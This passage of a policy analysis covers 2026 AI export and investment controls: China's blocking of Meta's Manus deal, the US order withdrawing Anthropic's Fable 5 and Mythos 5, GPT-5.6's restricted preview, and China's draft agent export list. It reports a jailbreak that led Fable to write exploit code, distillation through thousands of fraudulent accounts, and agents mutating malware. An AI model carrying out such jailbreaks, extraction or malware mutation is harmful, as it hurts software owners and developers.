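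Know-how is harder to copy than code, and Meta was evidently willing to pay for it. But Manus's engineers had been part of Meta for months by the time Meta cut them off from its systems, so Meta's staff may already have learned much of what they knew. The order also did not keep Meta out of the market, since Huxiu names Meta's own Muse agent, which passed five million downloads in 22 days, as a competitor to Manus. Protecting the technology may have been part of the motive, but the order came too late to protect it well.

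The data argument is even weaker, because Manus aimed its product at users abroad and had blocked access from China. It may still have held data from its early days there.

A second explanation is that Beijing wanted to stop founders from building AI companies in China and then moving them abroad to sell. This fits the timing better, because an order can deter other founders even if the technology has already left China. The MOFCOM-linked researcher said that more companies might follow Manus's example if the government did not stop such moves. The lawyer whose view redsillicon relays thought that Manus, with about a hundred people, hardly mattered to Chinese AI, but that the precedent did. Trivium China makes a similar point by asking what would stop a more important company, such as DeepSeek, from leaving the same way.

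Other official actions also point to deterrence. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) reports that, about a month before the order, Beijing warned the founders of AI companies against transferring talent abroad. Another Chinese startup, MicoMind, then distanced itself from American businesses. State-linked commentators insisted that Beijing was discouraging companies only from avoiding its rules, not from expanding abroad. That is consistent with deterrence, since a company can sell to foreign customers without having a foreign owner.

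The order's timing needs no special explanation, though some observers connected it with President Trump's visit to Beijing, due in May, less than a month after the order. A cancelled deal could give Chinese negotiators something to trade. Zhou gives the stages of a security review as 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the order came roughly 70 working days after MOFCOM announced a review in January. The authorities have not said when the security review itself began, so these figures show only that the date was compatible with an ordinary timetable.

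The deal would also have been a poor bargaining chip, because Washington did not seem to want it restored. Geopolitechs observes that the White House and Congress stayed silent, perhaps because some American officials had doubts about the purchase. Meta and Manus were still separating in June, after the visit was due, which makes it less likely that Beijing meant to trade the deal away. Beijing may still have timed the order to look firm before the talks, but there is no direct evidence of this.

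Deterrence is therefore the most convincing of the three explanations, though it depends partly on the first. Beijing would have little reason to keep agent companies in China unless it valued them or the people who build them.

### What an investment order can stop

Investment review lets a government control who owns an agent company, but not who uses its product. Manus still sells its agent to customers outside China, including in countries that compete with China. Meta could also try to hire Manus's engineers without buying the company.

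Trivium China warns that the precedent may also make founders too cautious, or lead them to leave China before they have built anything valuable or avoid starting companies there at all. Bloomberg reported in April that regulators planned to require government approval before leading technology companies could take American money. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* that an NDRC spokesman denied that China had ever told its technology companies to refuse foreign investment.

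Before the order, Morgan Lewis explains, companies that had moved from China to Singapore could argue that they were no longer Chinese and that American limits on investing in Chinese AI did not apply to them. China's claim to authority over Manus gives US regulators a reason to reject that argument. China could stop such a company from selling itself to an American buyer, and American investors could avoid it because it still counts as Chinese.

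## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. This was the first time the United States had used export law to control who could use a model. China's restriction in the Manus case applied to who could own an agent company.

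### Earlier plans to control weights

Earlier American plans dealt with model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the rule as controls on advanced chips and "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights". Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The rule did not cover open-weight models. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, a company could qualify to receive weights without an individual licence if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an allied or partner country.

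A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation.

The rule never had much effect. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Even if enforced, the rule would not have stopped anyone abroad from using an American model as a service.

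The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in May 2024, would have broadened BIS's powers. It would have given BIS explicit authority to require licences for exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and let it stop Americans from helping foreigners build such systems. Its sponsors were partly concerned about open-weight models, which were hard to control under existing law. A House committee approved the bill, but Congress did not pass it, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on older law.

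### The executive order and the letter

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

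The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" for developers. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model met the standard, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose trusted partners who would receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

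Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, long before the agencies' deadline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, quotes Lutnick's requirement that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

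Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain what created that risk.

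### What the government was worried about

Several people publicly explained the order after it was issued. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

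Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, they turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the one exploit. If these results are right, withholding Fable from China would not have denied it any capability that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated.

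The comparison does not show whether the same trick would have worked on harder tasks, where the model behind Fable is much stronger than the others. Anthropic says the trick exposed none of those stronger abilities, and the government has not published evidence that it did. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, judged both the original and the improved safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, but it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view.

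Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Unlike export licences, which several departments must approve, the letter did not need any other department's approval.

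### Why a ban on foreigners removed the models for everyone

Anthropic had to comply at once and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also required a licence for foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Ohio. It would also have blocked Americans abroad, who did not need a licence. Many customers reach a model through another company's product, in which case Anthropic may know only the company.

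The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the damage would have been far smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities, which it does not do for privacy reasons. This is probably true, but asking users would not have been enough. With criminal penalties at stake, a company would want to see documents, and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could perhaps have readmitted Americans gradually as they proved their citizenship, but it would have had to build an identity system that it would no longer need if the talks succeeded.

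This explanation fits Mythos less well, because only a few organisations had it and Anthropic knew which ones. But those organisations presumably employed foreigners too. Until the order changed, Anthropic could not let its own foreign staff use the models, even to work on the safeguards that had caused the dispute.

### The terms of return

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos for approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Approving whole organisations instead of individuals solved the problem of checking nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and the restrictions on Fable stayed in place.

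Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports three conditions from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

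Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, but the company was still negotiating access to Mythos for many of its partners, including all those abroad.

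### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to restrict its next model, although no export order against it is publicly known. On June 26, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) goes further and reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 companies.

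OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. It also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for general release after further tests by CAISI. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The company had complied but objected to the procedure, saying such access rules should not become "the long-term default". Unlike the order to Anthropic, the preview excluded ordinary American users by design.

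### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights. If a foreign engineer at Anthropic can copy them, the company has probably released controlled technology to that person. But a rule about weights would affect a few employees and not customers, who send requests to a computer that Anthropic controls and receive only answers.

BIS has treated that kind of exchange as a service. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. The same reasoning applies to deemed exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security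 Act, would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests many members thought BIS lacked that power.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the control list includes some items for carrying out cyberattacks. If a model explains how to build such an item, the explanation might be controlled technology, and the user clearly receives it. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. Most of what Fable produces, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, could not count as controlled technology. The government would therefore have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

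The deemed-export rule is also poorly suited to a mass-market product. It suits a laboratory that knows its staff and can apply for a licence before a foreign engineer joins a project. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that if access counts as a deemed export, a transfer can occur even when the user and the model are both in the United States. A company with millions of users would have to treat each user's access as a possible export, and individually validated licensing could not handle applications on that scale.

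The second legal ground in the letter, section 744.22, raises a different difficulty because it concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, while the order covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The government could correctly answer that a hostile service can buy an account through a middleman in any country, but that middleman could also be American.

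On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which could give a judge grounds to dismiss the case without deciding whether access to the models is an export.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, since developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler came close to confirming it at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at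 our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's procedure.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence under export law without contradicting the order's text. Just Security argues that a permit system with no plausible basis in statute would quickly fail in court, so the government's power to compel developers depends heavily on whether access to a service counts as an export.

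Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary sense, because it had to apply for one and faced prosecution if it went ahead without it. OpenAI's case was less formal. It could in principle have refused, but doing so two weeks after the letter to Anthropic would have been a large risk. The system lacks the usual features of licensing, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, which lets the government act faster but also makes abuse easier.

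The order's defenders stress speed, because an attacker can use a jailbreak within hours, while writing a rule takes months. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, explains the case for stopping a possible leak first and settling the technical argument later, given that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

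Critics object mainly to the discretion this gives officials, and the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use strengthens that objection. Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that hostility was not the whole explanation, but it may still be one reason officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution and made only a request to OpenAI.

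The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner could still not say which models the framework covered or who had access to it (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Allies and foreign customers

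The Diffusion Rule had made exceptions for companies from allied countries, but the June order made none. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but under the order it needed a licence to use the model, as any other foreign body did. Axios reports that losing the two models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The first relaxation did not help them much because, according to Anthropic, the organisations that regained Mythos in June were American.

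Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed its own AI. Outside Europe, Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also treats the American framework as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run the AI it depends on without another government's permission. These reactions show that dependence on American models had become a political issue, but they come from a few politicians and analysts, and a change in what governments buy or build would be much stronger evidence. According to Conner, it is still unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with allied governments.

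RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a bank in Frankfurt that downloads one can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, even if it is some months behind the best. The risk of another withdrawal without notice might persuade a customer to keep a second model ready, although nineteen days without Fable would not by themselves justify switching.

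### Distillation as a reason to limit access

The usual argument for treating access as a transfer of technology is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A rival can do it without permission by sending a large number of prompts to a service, saving the answers and training its model to reproduce them. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y₁, y₂, …*, training reduces

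L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the probability that the rival's model gives to each token of the answer, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. As *L* falls, the copied answer becomes the one the rival's model is most likely to give. The answers can include an agent's tool calls and its corrections after a failed step, so the rival can copy some of the skill of working through a long task. It still needs a good model of its own to start from and chips to train it on.

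American developers have published some evidence that this happens. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, focused on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so a developer could not identify such an account by its number of requests alone. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

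China's embassy in Washington rejected the White House's accusation as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in material published with its 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models. This reply came a few months before Anthropic described the accounts and does not address them.

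Anthropic can see what passes through its service, so its evidence that someone collected answers in bulk is fairly strong, although outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. It cannot see what those companies did with the answers, so no one can tell from the number of exchanges how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude and how much from its developers' own work. American developers also have a commercial interest in restricting these competitors.

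The public accounts of why the government acted in June concern the jailbreak, not distillation. Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue in court that distillation is a reason to treat access as a release of technology, but doubts that the argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Handing over object code is not a deemed export even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious kind of extraction, though the comparison would be less convincing if distilling a model turned out to be much easier than reverse-engineering a program.

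A ban on foreign users would not stop most distillation through fraudulent accounts, or most attackers' use of resold access. A limited release like that of GPT-5.6 works better, because 20 known companies are much easier to watch than millions of anonymous accounts. But the protection ends when the model goes on general sale, which OpenAI's model did after 13 days.

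## China's proposed export controls on agent technology

China had no export rule written for AI agents when it ordered Meta to give up Manus in April 2026. On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed one. Their Announcement No. 48 (2026) would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Chinese companies could still let customers abroad use their models and agents over the internet, but they would often need a licence to hand over the technology itself.

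### A draft list and a duty already in force

The draft list would ban exports of 14 technologies and require a licence to export the other 26. The public had until November 15 to comment on which technologies it covers, the performance figures that define them and the exceptions. As of early December, the ministries did not appear to have published a final version.

A duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement and will last until the final list replaces it. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must report the sender, the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price through a MOFCOM website. Four events trigger the duty:

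- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM tells the company to register for some other reason.

Exports that had begun by October 16 but were not complete also count. MOFCOM says in a Q&A published with the draft that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

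The announcement describes no approval step, so registering is different from applying for a licence. The announcement treats all 40 technologies alike, including those that the draft would ban. For now, registration mainly gives MOFCOM information about who is exporting what. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) cites trade lawyer Ting Peng as saying that registration could affect cross-border investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology transfers.

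### The benchmarks for agents

Chinese agencies had already defined agents in a May 2026 policy document as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (Sinocism's translation). That definition would cover even a simple booking assistant, so the draft list adds numerical criteria to narrow it. Rong (2026) gives the figures from the announcement's annex in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*.

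| Restricted technology | Benchmarks it must meet |
|---|---|
| Autonomous planning | Divides a goal into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it and at least 90% success on the subtasks |
| Coordination of several agents | Runs at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reaches at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |
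| Game-theoretic decisions | Plans at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once; decides within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; and beats 90% of people on standard game benchmarks |

An agent needs to meet only one row to require a licence, but it must meet every benchmark in that row.

The planning benchmarks are less demanding than they look. If subtasks are independent, an agent that succeeds at 90% of them will complete a chain of 20 only about 12% of the time. The same calculation implies that Mythos Preview succeeded at about 96% of steps on AISI's simulated company network in April. Many commercial agents could therefore meet the benchmarks without being close to the best. The number of subtasks also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. The calendar repair could be four subtasks, or twenty if opening a file counts as one.

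The time limit for coordination is harder to interpret. If 60 agents shared one job and took twice as long as a single agent, using them would be a waste of money. The limit makes more sense if each agent has its own job. The agents would then finish 60 jobs in at most the time one agent needs for two, which is at least 30 times the output. Consistency presumably measures how often the agents' results agree.

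For tool use, the condition on combinations is the stricter one. An agent that used each tool correctly 90% of the time would get three in a row right only 73% of the time. It would need about 96.5% accuracy on each tool to reach 90% on three. Exporters would also need to know what counts as a tool, because an agent with a command line can run hundreds of programs through what its scaffold defines as a single tool.

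The entry for game-theoretic decisions seems to describe a different kind of system from agents built on large language models. Those agents often take seconds to choose a step, so few could direct ten units within a fifth of a second, as programs trained to play fast strategy games can. Rong names systems from NetEase, Tencent and the start-up Inspir.ai that have beaten 99% of human players at games such as *StarCraft II*. The companies could keep selling their games abroad, but they would need a licence to export the decision-making software behind them. Rong places this entry in the field of defence technology, and the same abilities could help direct a group of drones.

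Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would ban, not just restrict, exports of high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. According to Rong, "high-performance" means that the agent meets the benchmarks for restricted agents. The ban would therefore not cover a weak agent made for a government office, or a strong general-purpose agent that the army and thousands of companies use.

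The ban could protect China's own systems, since a foreign intelligence service could study an agent that runs a Chinese ministry's network and look for ways to mislead it. It could also keep Chinese military technology from foreign armies. The published wording fits both aims.

### Controlling agents separately from models

Because agents have separate entries, a company may need a licence to export a scaffold even if it has never trained a model. This closes the gap that the Manus case exposed in the old catalogue. Rong thinks agent frameworks from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu could need licences if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there.

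The benchmarks measure a scaffold and a model together, which makes them hard to apply when a company wants to export only the scaffold. An agent that picks the right tool 85% of the time with one model might do so 93% of the time with a newer one, passing the 90% mark without any change to the scaffold. If the buyer can choose the model, the exporter cannot be sure how the agent will perform after delivery. MOFCOM could solve this by naming a reference model for the tests, though it would have to update its choice often.

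A company could also export a model that falls below the model thresholds but would meet the agent benchmarks when run in a foreign scaffold. The agent entries would not obviously apply, because the company would be exporting only a model.

The controls may also withhold little from a buyer who already has a strong model, since good scaffolds are easy to find. A licence requirement would matter most for a product's unpublished material, such as source code, test results and records of which designs failed.

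### Three thresholds for models

The draft would ban exports of models offered as a service if they were trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security and the economy. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) explains that these rules depend on where the data came from and apply to models of any size.

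According to Rong, core model technology would also need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute (the threshold in the abandoned American Diffusion Rule), has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

The thresholds for compute and parameters can give very different answers. A common estimate of training compute is

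C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Those are the active parameters.

Take a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

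6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model just meets the parameter threshold, but training it uses only 9% of the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens, eleven times the original 30 trillion, to reach that threshold. If all 2 trillion parameters were active, training on the original 30 trillion tokens would require 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the threshold. The estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add a lot of compute, but that training would have to use ten times as much compute as the main training run to bring this model up to the threshold.

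The parameter threshold therefore suits a country whose developers have to use chips sparingly. A control list based on compute alone could miss most of their large models. Rong reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. But parameter count is only a rough measure of ability, and a developer could stay below the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion.

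The ranking would cover some models that stay below both numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong places it in the global top ten. But a model's rank would depend on which comparison MOFCOM uses and on what other companies do. A model in tenth place could drop out if a foreign company launched a better one, or move up if another model disappeared, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did for nineteen days in June. A company negotiating a sale over several months might therefore not know at the start whether it would need a licence at the end.

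The same draft covers some of the hardware and software used to train and run these systems. Rong lists chip design technology and methods for connecting and managing clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to transfer the software for running such a cluster to a buyer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, but it could sell finished chips without one.

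### Malware and the search for flaws

MOFCOM names two cyber entries in its questions and answers. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws.

Mutating code means changing it so that security products no longer recognise it. Agents were already doing this in the suspected Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted. There is little legitimate trade in tools for this outside security testing. Searching for flaws is as useful to a software company as to an intruder, which is probably why the draft would allow licences for it.

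It may be hard to tell a specialised tool for finding software flaws from a good coding agent. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, yet it found thousands of serious flaws. MOFCOM says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical benchmarks, but it gives none for the two cyber entries in its public answers. Without a benchmark, a company that exports an ordinary coding agent might have to consider whether the agent's ability to find flaws brings it under the controls.

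An export ban would have little effect on criminals because they ignore licensing rules. It could stop a Chinese security company from selling an attack tool to a foreign government or private customer.

### One company, four ways to reach foreign customers

A hypothetical company in Chengdu has an office agent but no model of its own. The agent sends each step to whichever model the customer prefers. Because the agent can choose among 300 tools and meets the accuracy benchmarks, it is a restricted technology under the draft. The model thresholds do not apply because the company exports no model.

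**Open release.** The company could publish its code for anyone to download. MOFCOM says open releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted almost as soon as the company files. Once public, the code would fall outside the controls, and a buyer in any country could adapt it. For now, the company would probably have to register before publishing, as Yuyuan Tantian says DeepSeek and MiniMax have done. Anything it kept back, such as the records it used to improve the agent, would still need a licence.

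The company could let foreign customers use the agent through a website while keeping its code on servers in China. MOFCOM says that offering restricted models through an app, a website or an API is not a technology export. Its statement refers to models, but the underlying test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so the agent would not need a licence either. If the company copied the agent to its own cloud servers in Frankfurt to make it faster for European users, the technology would have moved, but the company could qualify for an automatic licence.

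**Local installation abroad.** A bank in Dubai might want the agent on its own machines so that its files never leave the building. MOFCOM counts local deployment of restricted technology abroad as an export, so the company would have to apply for an ordinary licence. But MOFCOM also says that products made with listed technology are exempt, as is "lightweight" deployment of models on users' own devices. The company might therefore argue that it was only selling a finished program. MOFCOM does not explain in its answers how to distinguish a finished product or a lightweight installation from a controlled deployment.

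**Sale to a foreign owner.** If an American company bought the Chengdu company, the change of control would already trigger registration. According to Rong, the final list would also restrict changes of control. Even with a licence, the sale might not pass the NDRC's separate security review, which undid the Manus purchase.

Moving to Singapore before the sale would no longer avoid the catalogue. China's regulations on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that Article 13 of the regulations applies the catalogue to technology companies transfer as part of an investment abroad. This includes technology they license, provide through technical services or contribute in return for shares. If the Chengdu company gave its code to a new Singapore subsidiary, that transfer alone could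 require a licence.

The company would be in a much worse position if it had built its agent mainly for a Chinese ministry. The draft would then ban the agent's export, so the company could not get a licence to install it abroad. It presumably could not get automatic approval for an open release either. It might not even be able to offer the agent as a service, because MOFCOM's assurance refers only to restricted models.

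### Official reasons and outside explanations

MOFCOM describes the revision as routine. It has updated the catalogue several times since 2001, and it says the changes target no country and follow international practice. Its main reason for the AI entries is that non-state groups or malicious buyers could use technology such as self-directed malware against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The ministry also says it wants AI to stay under human control.

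Concern about misuse explains the cyber entries well, but the general agent benchmarks less well. Under the draft, a company could publish a restricted agent's code online, where criminals could download it, or sell access to the agent in almost any country, without an ordinary licence. The draft's rules are also loosest for open models, which the NCSC partly blames for the autumn's cheap attacks.

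Even so, officials seem genuinely concerned about agent security. Beijing limited the use of the open-source agent OpenClaw in state bodies during 2026, even as some local governments promoted it. Both policies make some sense, since an agent with access to files and accounts could do far more damage in a ministry than in a small start-up, and the central government also wants businesses to adopt agents quickly. But the restrictions on OpenClaw concern how people use an agent inside China, and are not a reason to stop a Chinese company from selling one abroad.

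China more likely proposed the agent entries to keep companies and their technology in the country. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a brief from July 2026, reports that MOFCOM had been asking leading companies how to prevent Western buyers from acquiring advanced technology and "star start-ups". Its account relies on two people involved in the discussions. This aim fits the draft, in which three of the four triggers for registration involve ownership, licensing or control. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, also speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies.

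*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on the May 2026 policy document, had already described the Manus order as a sign that Beijing considered agents strategically sensitive. The October draft is stronger evidence, because it names agents as a category and would apply to every company.

The list would do less to keep individual engineers in the country. None of the first three triggers covers someone who resigns and takes a job in California, though the new employer would gain much of the same knowledge. China would have to use other means to prevent that, such as travel restrictions or better pay.

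Some observers see the draft mainly as a response to Washington. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places it among China's efforts to limit transfers of tools important to its rivalry with the United States. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, thinks the draft shows how fragile the two countries' trade truce is and that the United States may retaliate. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and revised some AI entries as the technology changed, so it was not a quick reply to anything that happened in October. The officials may still have had years of American chip controls in mind, and MOFCOM points out that other major economies already restrict such exports.

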